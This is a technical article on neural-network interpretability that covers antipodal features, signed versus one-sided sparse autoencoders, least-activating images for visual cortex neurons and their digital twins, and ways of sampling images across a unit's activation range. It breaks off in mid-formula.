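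Whether there is one signed feature or two one-sided features is a question only where values can be negative. They can be negative along a direction, or in a layer without a ReLU, such as the residual stream of a Vision Transformer, which is the running sum to which each block adds its output. The question doesn't arise for the output of a ReLU unit such as CLIP's Trump neuron, because that output can't be negative.

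### Two features on one line

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. With two features and one dimension, such a network can ignore one of the features, or it can store both by giving them the weights 1 and −1:

h = x₁ − x₂

ReLU(h) then recovers x₁, and ReLU(−h) recovers x₂. Elhage and colleagues use "antipodal" for features that point in exactly opposite directions.

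| x₁ | x₂ | h | ReLU(h) | ReLU(−h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readout is perfect when only one feature is present, because the ReLU for the other feature receives a negative number and returns zero. When both are present, the weaker feature reads as zero and the stronger one reads too low. If they are equally strong, the code is the same as if neither were present.

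How much this matters depends on how often the features occur together. In the data of Elhage and colleagues, a feature is usually absent and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. If it is present with probability p, ignoring it gives an average squared error of p/3 (leaving out biases, which change this slightly). The antipodal code makes errors only when both features are present, which happens with probability p² if they are independent. Each output is then too low by the smaller of the two values. The square of that smaller value averages 1/6, so the average squared error summed over both outputs is p²/3. For features present 5% of the time, sharing the line produces a twentieth as much error as ignoring one of them.

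So two features can share a line without being opposites. They can even occur independently of each other, provided that both are rare. Networks with 400 independent features and 30 dimensions tended to arrange them in antipodal pairs over a wide range of sparsity. Features that never occur together are even more likely to share a line. When Elhage and colleagues trained a network with two such pairs and two dimensions, it tended to place the features in each pair opposite one another, whereas features that always occurred together tended to get perpendicular directions.

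Wheels and eyes rarely occupy the same spot in a photograph, so a network could represent them as opposite ends of one direction. It could do the same with true opposites such as dark and bright. Elhage and colleagues warn, though, that the neat geometry they found may be partly specific to their toy networks, and the features of a real network vary in frequency and importance.

### Codes that cannot be negative

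Researchers often look for a network's features with a sparse autoencoder. Its encoder turns a layer's activations x into a long list of numbers z, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activations as Dz + b. Each column of D is a learned direction, or atom. In the common TopK version, the encoder keeps only the positive numbers among the k largest and sets the rest to zero.

Because the code must be non-negative, it can't represent −0.7 times an atom d by giving d the value −0.7. The dictionary needs another atom at −d, with a value of 0.7, or it loses the negative side of the axis. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) describes both outcomes as consequences of the constraint.

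The atoms of trained autoencoders often come in such pairs. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) found that in autoencoders for the language models GPT-2 and Gemma 2, the atoms active on the most inputs tend to have a near-opposite partner. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) analyses data that vary along only one axis and attributes these pairs to the training objective, which rewards sparse codes.

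The objective can produce two opposite atoms for one axis. Suppose values are spread evenly between −1 and 1. A single atom can cover the whole range if the bias b is at −1, but its average activation is then 1. Two opposite atoms, with the bias at 0, have a combined average activation of only 0.5, so a penalty on total activation favours the pair. If nearly all the data sat at the −1 end, a single atom would have the lower penalty. The number of atoms thus depends on the data's distribution as well as on what the axis means.

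Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025, *Into the Rabbit Hull*) trained an autoencoder with 32,000 atoms on DINOv2, a Vision Transformer that learned from images without labels. They found pairs of atoms pointing in opposite directions (antipodal pairs) and interpret each pair as the two poles of one signed axis. Both poles have some support in real data, because the method requires every atom to be a weighted average of actual activations. But two unrelated features that point in opposite directions would also produce such a pair, so the geometry alone doesn't favour the signed interpretation.

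*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) gives an example of an autoencoder dropping one side. Bal trained a toy network to compress 32 independent features into 8 dimensions, and the network represented 22 of them well. Bal then trained an autoencoder with 128 atoms on the compressed representations. The usual test, which compares directions but ignores their sign, counted all 22 features as recovered, but two of them were matched to atoms pointing the opposite way. The atom matched to feature 8 fired on every sample containing feature 1, the antipodal partner of feature 8, and on none of the 500 samples containing feature 8 itself, so someone using this atom to monitor feature 8 would never detect it.

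Even so, forcing the atom to a negative value raised feature 8 in the network's output and barely affected other features. The network could still use the negative side of the line, although it never appeared in the autoencoder's activations. Bal found five such cases across two autoencoders, all from one small network, so they show that this can happen but not how common it is.

Bal generated the 32 features independently, so each antipodal pair in this network is two separate features. A signed code could represent each pair with a single atom and reconstruct the activations very well, but it would merge two features into one.

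### Keeping the sign

Zhu and colleagues replaced TopK with a rule that keeps the k values with the largest absolute size and leaves their signs alone:

AbsTopK(u)ᵢ = uᵢ if |uᵢ| is among the k largest, and 0 otherwise

For u = (3, −4, 1, 0.5) and k = 2, TopK keeps 3 and 1, while AbsTopK keeps 3 and −4.

Their main illustration uses pairs of sentences that differ in one word, "man" or "woman". A single feature of the new autoencoder is positive on "man" and negative on "woman". This is a natural example of a signed concept, but it doesn't rule out two one-sided features on the same line. Each sentence has only one of the two words in the position that varies, so the experiment never includes the case where two features would interfere.

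Zhu and colleagues compared AbsTopK with two one-sided autoencoders, TopK and JumpReLU, on GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma2-2B and Qwen3-4B. AbsTopK usually had the lowest reconstruction error. They also ran six tests of how well the features support probing and editing, at two layers of each model. AbsTopK was best in 40 of the 48 comparisons, tied in one and lost seven. In a separate test, they used a feature to make Qwen3-4B refuse harmful requests. At layer 18, AbsTopK raised the safety score from 17.0 to 81.3. The one-sided autoencoders raised it to 79.1 and 78.2, and lost slightly more accuracy on general questions.

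These are good results for the method, but they are weak evidence about how many concepts an axis represents. Using one atom instead of two for a pair of unrelated features improves reconstruction just as much as merging the two poles of a real axis.

### A second test, including a vision model

A later comparison did not reproduce the advantage in reconstruction. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) wanted autoencoders that learn the same features in every training run. They tested signed codes on synthetic data, then on activations from Pythia-160M and DINOv2. They used 4,096 atoms in every test, with 40 active at a time on the real activations.

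On synthetic data, switching from TopK to AbsTopK reduced the reconstruction error from 0.447 to 0.318 when the true directions were random, and from 0.357 to 0.303 when they were clustered. The learned dictionaries also became much more consistent between runs. But the synthetic data favoured AbsTopK, because Nelson and colleagues drew the true coefficients from a normal distribution that made every feature equally likely to be positive or negative. A one-sided autoencoder would have needed 8,192 atoms to cover both ends of 4,096 directions.

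On real activations the error went up, from 0.166 to 0.177 on Pythia-160M and from 0.217 to 0.235 on DINOv2. Nelson and colleagues suggest that differences in training explain the conflict with Zhu and colleagues. They then added two remedies to AbsTopK. The first is a penalty during training that keeps atoms the encoder tends to use together from pointing in similar directions. The second, added on top of it, is an encoder that revises its code in five steps instead of computing it in one. For DINOv2, the results were as follows:

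| Autoencoder | Reconstruction error | Overlap of active features | Difference between codes | Similarity of dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.217 | 0.519 | 0.442 | 0.836 |
| AbsTopK | 0.235 | 0.524 | 0.424 | 0.862 |
| AbsTopK with penalty | 0.237 | 0.585 | 0.372 | 0.846 |
| AbsTopK with penalty and five steps | 0.191 | 0.356 | 0.451 | 0.807 |

The last three columns compare autoencoders trained from different random starts. The overlap is the number of features active in both, divided by the number active in either. With 40 active features each, an overlap of 0.52 means that two autoencoders share about 27 of them. Allowing negative values hardly changes this number. The penalty raises it to about 30, and the five-step encoder reduces it to about 21.

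On DINOv2, signed codes alone make the dictionary slightly more stable but the reconstruction about 8% worse. Adding the penalty makes the codes more stable but does not fix the worse reconstruction. The five-step encoder has the lowest error of the four but also the least stable features, and no version beats TopK on every measure. Nelson and colleagues did not try the five-step encoder with a one-sided code, so its low error can't be attributed to signed codes.

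The increase in error is odd, because with the same dictionary and the same k, the best signed code can never be worse than the best one-sided code. Every one-sided code is also a valid signed code. The increase must therefore come from how the autoencoder learns its dictionary or chooses its codes. Perhaps many features in DINOv2 are one-sided. A large negative value on the atom for such a feature means only that the activations point away from it. TopK discards that value, but AbsTopK may use one of its 40 places for it. An encoder with several steps could correct the mistake, which would fit that encoder's low error. Nelson and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

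The two groups also got conflicting results on a test that removes an unwanted association, such as the one between gender and profession, by setting features to zero. AbsTopK scored best at all eight layers that Zhu and colleagues examined, but on Pythia-160M, Nelson and colleagues found that it scored lower than TopK (0.330 versus 0.381). They point out that zero clearly means "absent" only in a one-sided code. Setting a true man–woman axis to zero should still work well, because zero means neither. But if an atom holds two unrelated features, setting it to zero removes both, including one that the researcher wanted to keep.

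### Evidence that would tell them apart

To tell whether a direction in a vision network represents one signed feature or two one-sided features, a researcher could start with the images between its two ends. If the direction represents one signed feature, these images should show recognizable intermediate cases, such as a straight line between an arch and a bowl, or a grey patch between a black one and a white one. If it represents two separate features, most of these images should contain neither.

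Smoothly changing values alone, however, don't show that a direction is one signed feature, because a wheel fading into the background also gradually lowers the value to zero. The researcher should therefore morph the content at one end into the content at the other at full contrast, and check whether ordinary photographs include the steps in between. Photographs contain many gently curved lines, for example, but hardly anything halfway between a wheel and an eye.

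Images that contain the content from both ends at the same position are more informative. A patch can't be both darker and lighter than mid-grey, so a signed brightness axis has no such images. An eye painted on the hub of a wheel is unusual but possible. If wheels and eyes are two features on one line, their contributions should cancel, as in the table for h. But a low value alone is weak evidence, because opposite contributions to a dot product cancel whatever they represent. The researcher also needs to check whether later layers still detect the wheel and the eye. If they detect both, the network must represent at least one of them along other directions too.

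The best evidence is probably how later layers use each end, provided the test is not linear. If a later value is w·x, moving x along the direction v changes it by w·v per step, so one end raises the value and the other lowers it, even if v is a random direction. Fel and colleagues use a measure with the same problem to find which concepts matter for classification, segmentation and depth estimation. They multiply a concept's average activation by its alignment with a linear readout. Two exactly opposite atoms have equal and opposite alignments with every readout, so the ratio of their scores is the same for every class and task, even if one atom is used for wheels and the other for eyes.

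A better test would remove one end at a time. If v has length 1 and h = v·x, replacing x with

x − min(h, 0) × v

raises negative values of h to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Using max instead of min removes the positive end. (If the direction's neutral value isn't zero, the researcher should measure h from that value.) The researcher then runs the rest of the network and records what changes. If removing the negative end affects only outputs related to eyes, and removing the positive end affects only those related to wheels, the direction holds two features. If both removals distort the same judgement, such as how bright a scene is, a single signed property is more likely.

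Finding that later units read the two ends separately doesn't settle the question either. InceptionV1's paired Gabor filters read the two signs of a contrast separately, but an edge that is dark on the left and one that is dark on the right are still two values of one property. Supporting the two-feature interpretation therefore requires evidence that later layers use the ends for unrelated purposes, as well as photographs in which both ends' contents occur.

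## Least activating images for neurons in visual cortex

A neuron in the brain cannot fire fewer than zero spikes per second, so its output has the same lower limit as a ReLU's. But many neurons in the visual cortex keep firing while the animal looks at a blank grey screen. An image can therefore lower such a neuron's firing rate as well as raise it, and the neurons that receive the neuron's signal can respond to the difference.

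In a simple model, the firing rate is

r = max(0, b + d)

where b is the baseline rate and d is the effect of the image. With a baseline of 20 spikes per second, effects of −5 and −15 give rates of 15 and 5. With a baseline of 1, both give 0. The neuron with the low baseline resembles curve detector 379 in InceptionV1, which is below zero on most images. The one with the high baseline resembles a ReLU unit with a large positive bias. Such neurons can show what the low end of a unit looks like when later stages have access to it.

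### Digital twins

In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Franke, Karantzas and colleagues (2026) examined which images activate neurons most and least in macaques and mice. In macaques, they recorded 453 neurons in V1, the first cortical area to process visual input, and 394 in V4, a middle stage that responds to shape, texture and colour, using two animals for each area. In eight mice, they recorded 598 neurons in V1 and 476 in two areas beside it.

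A macaque saw between 7,500 and 15,000 different images in a session, each for 120 milliseconds. These are too few to find the images that suppress a neuron most. Responses to single presentations are also very noisy, because a neuron with a baseline of 20 spikes per second fires only about twice in the 100-millisecond window used for V4.

Franke and colleagues trained digital twins, which are neural networks that predict how each recorded neuron responds to an image. The V4 twin starts from a ResNet50 image classifier with fixed weights. For each neuron, it learns a position in one of the middle layers and a weight for every unit there, after the ReLU. Each model neuron is a direction in an artificial network, followed by a function that keeps the predicted rate positive. For a weighted sum z, this function is z + 1 when z is positive and eᶻ when z is negative. Unlike a ReLU, it has a gradient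 that never reaches zero, so an optimizer can minimize the predicted rate directly. The V1 twin uses an early layer of another classifier, ConvNeXt, and adjusts the classifier's weights to fit the recordings.

To check the twins, Franke and colleagues showed 75 test images for V1 and 150 for V4 many times and averaged the recorded responses. They kept only neurons whose predicted and average responses had a correlation above 0.4. This left 443 neurons in V1 (98%) and 205 in V4 (52%).

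### Images at both ends

To synthesize images, the optimizer started from several noise images and took 256 gradient steps to raise or lower the neuron's response. It changed the pixels for V1, but for V4 it changed only the phases of the Fourier transform, which determine where the waves line up, and kept the waves' strengths at their average for 10,000 photographs. Franke and colleagues also screened 1.2 million ImageNet photographs and 200,000 rendered scenes, each with a simple textured object in front of a textured background. Every image had the same overall contrast within the receptive field, so the optimizer could not lower a neuron's response by fading the image to grey.

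In V1, the most activating images showed edges and gratings, as expected. The least activating images also had structure, but differed from the most activating ones in several ways at once, including orientation, fineness of detail, phase and texture. Franke and colleagues compared these results with two standard models of V1 cells. A simulated simple cell, which is a linear filter, responded least to its preferred pattern with light and dark swapped, much like a unit in the first convolution of InceptionV1. A simulated complex cell, which responds to an edge whichever side is dark, had no coherent set of least activating images. Neither model explains the differences found in the recorded neurons.

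In V4, the most activating images contained curved contours, textures, colour combinations and sometimes eye-like shapes. The least activating images looked just as specific but contained different contours, colours and textures. In a plain-language summary of the study, Franke and Karantzas describe the two kinds of image as often "qualitatively different rather than simple inverses".

This applies only to neurons that respond to many images with varying strength. To identify them, Franke and colleagues used skewness, which is high when a neuron responds strongly to a few images and hardly at all to the rest. They found 315 neurons in V1 and 168 in V4 with a skewness below 2, and called these non-sparse. Neurons with higher baselines tended to have lower skewness.

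For all 168 non-sparse V4 neurons, the most activating images resembled one another more than they resembled random images, and so did the least activating images, according to DreamSim, a similarity model tuned to human judgements. In V1, this was true of the most activating images for 293 neurons and of the least activating images for 281. So about 82% of the well-modelled V4 neurons, and up to 63% of those in V1, have coherent images at both ends. The V4 share is 43% if all recorded neurons are counted.

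Random images are a weak control for similarity among the least activating images. A V4 model neuron is a weighted sum of ResNet50 units, and photographs with very low values of the same sum will probably have something in common whatever the weights are. Random weights would be a better control because they would show how much similarity comes just from selecting images with low values.

A second analysis gives stronger evidence that the least activating images matter. For each V4 neuron, Franke and colleagues measured how similar 200,000 images were to its most and least activating images, and used these two similarities to predict the twin's response. The similarities explained 23% of the variance on average for non-sparse neurons and 13% for sparse ones. Replacing the least activating images with random ones made the predictions significantly worse for non-sparse neurons but hardly changed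 them for sparse neurons.

### Checks on recorded neurons

Franke and colleagues also compared the twins' predictions with the recordings. For each neuron, they took the test images with the highest and lowest predicted responses and checked how the recorded responses to them ranked. For non-sparse neurons, the twins identified both the most and least activating images well, and the latter reduced firing below baseline. For sparse neurons, the image with the highest predicted response did activate the neuron strongly, but the image with the lowest could rank almost anywhere. This makes sense, because a neuron that is already nearly silent can't fire much less.

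These test images were ordinary photographs, not the most and least activating images from the large search. Franke and colleagues checked those extremes with separately trained models, which also placed them at the two ends of the range. But these models were trained on the same recordings, so they could share errors caused by the data.

In *A Tale of Two Tails*, Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026) trained models of V4 neurons in two macaques, searched 500,000 natural images for the most and least activating ones, and showed these to the animals in a later session. For the typical neuron, the median response to its most activating images was higher than 98.5% of its responses to random images, while the median response to its least activating images was higher than only 5.5%. The least activating images also produced lower responses than the blank grey screen that followed them. Some of that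 difference could be a rebound after the suppression, but at least one neuron's recorded response clearly fell below its baseline while the image was on.

Gondur and colleagues also compared natural images with synthesized ones in 130 neurons. The most exciting images of both kinds drove the neurons about equally well, but the least exciting natural images suppressed the real neurons significantly more than the synthesized ones did. The optimizer had probably exploited errors in the models, so a least exciting image synthesized on a digital twin may not be the image that suppresses the neuron most.

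The V4 recordings might have low skewness because an electrode can pick up several neurons at once, and adding up one-sided responses makes their distribution more symmetrical. Gondur and colleagues tested this explanation with highly skewed units from an artificial network. They had to add up the responses of about 400 units to match the low skewness of the recordings, whereas an electrode probably picks up two or three neurons.

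### The reviewers' objections

eLife published the study by Franke and colleagues with its reviews. One reviewer called the work "comprehensive and convincing". The other objected that "it remains unclear what exactly these axes are and how they arise". This reviewer also doubted that the term "dual-feature selectivity" was a major conceptual advance, because Tamura and colleagues had reported selective suppression by natural images in 2004.

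Franke and colleagues replied that the suppression involves several visual properties at once, more than any single known mechanism predicts. They also argued that neurons share these features, because images that excite one neuron often suppress others, even in another animal. Their reply describes the axes more clearly but does not explain how they arise. In the revised paper, they acknowledge that the recordings cannot show whether the suppression comes from direct inhibitory connections. They also report no consistent relationship between the features that excite a neuron and those that suppress it, though they have not yet measured this in detail.

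The reviewer raised a valid objection about contrast. Giving images equal overall contrast makes them comparable for a linear neuron, but a nonlinear neuron also responds to how the contrast is arranged. Franke and colleagues softened their claim and accepted that contrast could still explain part of the suppression.

The same reviewer asked whether the V4 results could be trusted when the twin failed for about half the neurons. Franke and colleagues attributed the failures to more complex tuning and to missing context, such as the parts of each image they had cropped away. They had analyzed only well-predicted neurons, which makes the results for those neurons more reliable but leaves open whether the excluded neurons behave the same way.

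The reviewers also questioned the skewness cutoff of 2 and the decision to use a twin to screen a million images that no animal had seen. The authors replied that skewness is continuous, that the cutoff is only for convenience, and that their main findings don't depend on it. They defended the twin by pointing out that no recording session could screen so many images and that separate models had confirmed the extremes. The revision added no analyses.

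### Describing both ends in words

In May 2026, Lad, Franke and colleagues, a team that overlapped with the previous one, tried to describe both ends of the neurons' response range in words. *Letting the Neural Code Speak* used the twins of 438 V1 neurons and 205 V4 neurons from the same recordings. The procedure had four steps.

1. Gemini 3.0 Pro, a model that processes text and images, wrote detailed captions for each neuron's 15 most and 15 least activating photographs.
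2. It condensed each set of captions into a short description of what excites or suppresses the neuron.
3. It turned each description into 15 prompts, from which the image generator Imagen 4.0 made new pictures.
4. The researchers tried many rotations, small shifts and small changes of scale for each picture, and kept the version with the most extreme response predicted by the digital twin.

They applied the same search to random photographs for comparison. The table shows how often at least one picture reached the highest or lowest 5% of responses to ImageNet photographs. They tested suppression only in non-sparse neurons.

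| Target | Neurons | Pictures from the description | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4, highest 5% | 205 | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, lowest 5% | 166 | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, highest 5% | 438 | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, lowest 5% | 343 | 56.6% | 23.5% |

The descriptions worked equally well for activation and suppression in V4, but much less well for suppression in V1. The V1 neurons seem to fall into two groups. The success rate was still 47.8% with a stricter target (the lowest 1%) and rose only to 59.5% with a looser one (the lowest 10%), so the descriptions were very effective for about half of the neurons and ineffective for about 40%.

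Lad and colleagues suggest that many kinds of image may suppress a V1 neuron, so one description cannot cover them all. They also suggest that language and image generators may be too imprecise about orientation and fine detail. Imprecision alone is a poor explanation, because it should make V1 neurons at least as hard to excite as to suppress, yet excitation succeeded for 96.1% of them. The variety of suppressive images fits better. The black-and-white detector in InceptionV1 has a similar asymmetry.

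Random photographs are again a fairly weak control. Franke and colleagues found that an image that draws an extreme response from one neuron tends to draw unusually high or low responses from others. Pictures based on another neuron's description might therefore succeed more often than random photographs, and comparing the two would show how specific the descriptions are.

The whole test also ran on the digital twin, so no monkey saw the new pictures. Lad and colleagues warn that ImageNet or similar photographs shaped every stage, from the captioning model to the twin. The descriptions may work less well on other kinds of image. A picture in the lowest 5% may still suppress the neuron less than the 15 photographs used to produce the description.

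### Baselines in artificial networks

The method carries over easily to artificial units, since the V4 twin already consists of directions in a ResNet50. It is even more reliable there in one respect, because the researcher minimizes the unit itself rather than a model of it whose errors the optimizer could exploit. The researcher can also read the pre-activation when the unit's output is zero, whereas spike counts do not show how far a silent neuron is below its firing threshold.

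The findings about neurons' least activating images do not apply as easily to units in artificial networks. Gondur and colleagues measured a median skewness of 0.87 in their V4 neurons. In ResNet50, the median skewness after the ReLU rose from 0.99 in an early layer to 2.06 in a middle layer and 4.43 in a late one, so most deep units resemble sparse neurons.

Least activating images also helped people less with artificial units than with model neurons from V4. Gondur and colleagues showed volunteers example images from one end of a unit's response range, both ends or neither, then asked which of two new images would produce the larger response. Adding least activating images to the most activating ones improved predictions for the V4 model neurons but made little difference for ResNet50 units. The experiment covered only ten units of each kind, but the result is consistent with the difficulty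 that Hamblin and colleagues' participants had with least activating images in later layers of InceptionV1.

Gondur and colleagues also tested how much the low end contributes to object recognition. When they kept only the high end of the V4 model neurons' responses, they needed 2.5 times as many neurons to match the accuracy of the full range. For ResNet50 units before the ReLU, the ratio was 1.6. A ratio of 1 would mean no benefit from the low end, so the negative pre-activations contain some useful information. Their interpretation that the low ends of ResNet50 units were not informative about objects therefore seems too strong.

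A ReLU doesn't always make a unit one-sided. In one layer of NASNetMobile, another image classifier, the median skewness after the ReLU was only 0.44, lower than in V4. Gondur and colleagues suspect that the network's many additions between layers raise the pre-activations so much that the units rarely output zero. Such a unit has something like a baseline, and the next layer receives different values for mild and strong suppression until the output reaches zero.

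Before interpreting a negative visualization, then, a researcher should check how often the unit is above zero on ordinary photographs. If it is positive on 95% of them, much of its lower range reaches the next layer, but if it is rarely positive, like curve detector 379, most of that range does not. Even when the next layer can use the low end, the low end does not necessarily show the opposite of the high end. Gondur and colleagues found that two V4 model neurons with similar most activating images usually had different least activating ones.

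## Reading a unit from images across its activation range

*Feature Visualization* points out that a dataset contains images at every level of a unit's activation, while optimization gives only the extremes. Most researchers who use dataset examples still look only at the few images with the highest activations, and those images are far from typical.

An idealized unit shows how far. Suppose its activations on 1.2 million images, roughly the size of ImageNet's training set, follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. The share of images with an activation above t is then

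P(a > t) = e⁻ᵗ

The median activation is 0.69. The top nine images start near 11.8, about 17 times the median, and on average only one image exceeds 14. An optimized image can produce an even higher activation because it doesn't have to come from the dataset.

### Choosing the sample

The table shows where different samples from this unit would fall. It divides the range from 0 to 14 into ten intervals of equal width, or the images into ten groups of equal size.

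| Sample | Activations | Images to choose from |
|---|---|---|
| Top nine images | 11.8 and above | 9 |
| Highest equal-width interval | 12.6 and above | 4 |
| Fifth equal-width interval | 5.6 to 7 | 3,300 |
| Lowest equal-width interval | 0 to 1.4 | 904,000 |
| Highest tenth of the images | 2.3 and above | 120,000 |
| Lowest tenth of the images | 0 to 0.11 | 120,000 |

Sampling images from equal-width intervals of activation shows what each level of activation means, but the lowest interval holds about 75% of the images and contributes only a tenth of the sample. Sampling from percentile groups, which each hold the same number of images, shows what the unit usually does but mostly misses the strong activations. Nine random images from the highest tenth have only an 8% chance of including one with an activation above 7.

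Percentiles also work badly after a ReLU. Curve detector 379 in InceptionV1 is positive in only 11% of cases, so at least eight of its ten groups would contain only zeros. Ranking by the pre-activation solves this.

Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017) used only the top of the range in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*. For each neuron, they averaged up to 100 image crops with at least 70% of its maximum activation, giving more weight to the stronger ones. In the exponential example, 67 of the 1.2 million images would qualify. They also plotted each neuron's activations in order of rank. Some neurons' activations fell steeply within the first few images, while others stayed high for hundreds, so the same cutoff can include all the images a neuron responds to strongly or only an arbitrary fraction of them.

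Researchers still work this way. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) used a vision-language model to judge from each neuron's 20 most activating images whether the neuron responds to a single feature. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) also starts from the top 20, but then generates new images of the suggested concepts and checks whether they activate the neuron. Lad and colleagues used images from both ends of the range for neurons in visual cortex, because the most activating images alone would show "only half of the encoding axis", but they left out the images in between.

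In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton divided the range from zero to each sparse autoencoder feature's highest activation into ten equal-width intervals and drew random images from each. Gorton shows one feature from each of five early layers and describes all five as quite interpretable across the whole range. The neurons most involved in representing these features were harder to read. Gorton offers these as examples and doesn't try to show how common they are.

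This scheme leaves out the negative side. A standard sparse autoencoder's feature activations can't be negative, but the values its encoder computes before the nonlinearity can be. The images that give a feature its lowest pre-nonlinearity values would show what suppresses it.

The intervals that Goh and colleagues used for CLIP neurons included negative values, but the negative side of a neuron's range is often much shorter than the positive side. If a neuron's values run from −6 to 30 standard deviations, fewer than two of ten equal intervals lie below zero. A researcher interested in the negative end would do better to divide each side separately.

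### The neuron for "Ghana"

One neuron sampled this way, in CLIP's RN50x4, responds to the word "Ghana" more than to any other country name. Goh and colleagues call it the East Africa neuron, although Ghana is in West Africa. It is one of three neurons in the model for different parts of Africa. Cammarata labelled more than 400 images from across its activation range without seeing their activations, as was done for the Trump neuron.

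The strongest activations came from flags, country names and other things that identify a nation, including maps, internet domains, phone companies and television networks. At medium activations, most images were about ethnicity, and the neuron responded to people of African descent. Its pre-activation was negative for people of other descent and for symbols associated with other countries, such as the British flag and the Tesla logo. Many of the most negative values came from weaponry, such as military vehicles and handguns.

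Goh and colleagues call this a "distinct regime change between medium and strong activations", the first they had found in a neuron they studied closely. They suggest that ethnicity is weak evidence of a region but is present in every photograph of a person, whereas a flag is strong evidence but rare. If so, flags and faces are both evidence of which part of the world the picture is about, and the neuron is not polysemantic in the usual sense.

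Medium activations are far more common than high ones. In the exponential example, values between 3 and 5 occur about 950 times as often as values above 10. So on most images that clearly activate this neuron, it is probably responding to what people look like. Anyone who looked only at the top images would probably describe it as a detector of national symbols and miss this possible source of bias.

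The weaponry is harder to explain. Goh and colleagues note that Ghana scores better than most African countries on the Global Peace Index, and wonder whether the neuron learned that weapons are not associated with Ghana. The caption explanation doesn't show why weapons in particular give the lowest values, since captions rarely mention Ghana whether the photograph shows weapons or kitchens.

### When the top images agree too well

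Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied a language model in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, the paper usually cited for the danger of relying on top examples. They found that the sentences that most activated neuron 221 seemed to share a simple theme, but the top sentences from another dataset shared a different one. They saw the same illusion with directions in activation space, and attribute it partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the datasets, each of which contains only a narrow slice of possible English sentences.

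The same could easily happen with images. If a unit responds to anything round with spokes, its top images in a collection of vehicles will all be wheels, and in a collection of fruit they will all be slices of orange. Each set looks coherent, but either one alone would lead to the wrong description of the unit.

Sampling the middle of the range doesn't fix this, because the vehicle collection contains no oranges. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing several datasets. Gorton cites their work as a reason to sample from ten intervals. This is sensible, but it solves a different problem, where a unit responds to other things at lower activations within the same dataset.

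The illusion applies equally to the least activating images. ImageNet has so many photographs of dogs that a unit's nine least activating images could all show dogs, even if its activation would be lower still for things that ImageNet hardly contains.

### A separate description for each range

One label may not be enough to describe a unit across its whole activation range, so *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) gives each part of the range its own label. The method extends compositional explanations, which match logical formulas to labelled regions of images but use only the top 0.5% of a unit's values. The best label is the one with the highest intersection over union, which is the area where the label and the activation overlap divided by the area that at least one of them covers.

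La Rosa and colleagues extended this to the rest of the range.

1. Collect all of a unit's non-zero values and sort them into five clusters with k-means, from lowest to highest.
2. For each cluster, mark the positions in every image where the unit's value falls within that cluster.
3. Search for the formula of up to three concepts, joined by AND, OR or AND NOT, that best matches those positions.

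They preferred clusters to percentiles because a percentile boundary can split the activations for a single concept. Each half may then overlap too little with the label for the search to find it. With ten or fifteen clusters, the search mostly repeated the same labels.

In a ResNet18 trained to recognize places, the lowest cluster had the best average fit, at 0.27, compared with 0.09 for the highest. That result is misleading. The labels for low activations were mostly combinations of colours such as "Black OR Blue OR Grey", and La Rosa and colleagues got the same kind of label in every cluster when they ran the method on untrained networks. It is what the search settles on when activations are random. They call such ranges unspecialized, and counted them in 128 units of each of two networks:

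| Network | Lowest | Second | Middle | Fourth | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, after a ReLU | 93% | 37% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| DenseNet161, no ReLU | 5% | 60% | 95% | 30% | 5% |

Without a ReLU, the random-looking labels are in the middle cluster, which contains the values near zero. The most negative values get such labels as rarely as the most positive ones. This is useful evidence about the negative end because the units were a random sample, whereas most examples of interpretable negative ends are hand-picked. It shows that training usually gives strongly negative values some relation to the content of an image. But a formula that joins three unrelated objects with OR also counts as specialized, so the result doesn't show that the negative end has a single concept, let alone one opposite to the positive end's.

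For units after a ReLU, the labels often became more specific as activation rose, from buildings or sky to particular objects. Unit 455, for example, responded to streets in increasingly specific contexts. The weaker activations also tended to surround the object that produced the stronger ones. A moderate activation at one position may therefore mean only that the object is nearby. A researcher who crops images around such positions could mistake the surroundings for a second concept.

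Other units responded to unrelated concepts in different ranges, such as windmills, closets and amusement parks for unit 368. La Rosa and colleagues inspected the 128 units by hand and judged that about 85% responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in the range. Earlier work had found this in 31% of units at the highest activations. Some increase is expected, because having more labels makes a mismatch more likely. If each of five ranges independently had a 31% chance of mixing unrelated concepts, 84% of units would mix them in at least one range.

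Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, avoid dividing the range at all. They describe a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, fitted to its activations on all images:

predicted activation = w₁ × P(concept 1) + w₂ × P(concept 2) + …

Each P is the probability that the image contains the concept, taken from human labels or from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. Concepts with larger weights produce higher activations, so one formula can cover several ranges. One formula for unit 136 in the last stage of ResNet-50 begins with snowmobile (2.78), ski (2.60) and sled (1.97). At lower activations, the unit responds to dog-like animals. Oikarinen and Weng treat snow and dogs as distinct roles, though they may not be entirely separate, since dogs pull sleds. Unit 140 responds to birds throughout its range, but to different kinds at different activation levels.

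Evidence that a network treats the ranges differently comes from language models. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) recorded neurons' activations on texts from labelled categories. For important neurons, each category's activations were roughly normally distributed, often with little overlap between categories. For neuron 1525 in Llama-3.2-3B, for instance, texts near the mean of the science distribution were science and technology news, those near the upper boundary had business themes, and those near the lower boundary were about world news or sports.

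They then assigned each category the range

[μ − τσ, μ + τσ]

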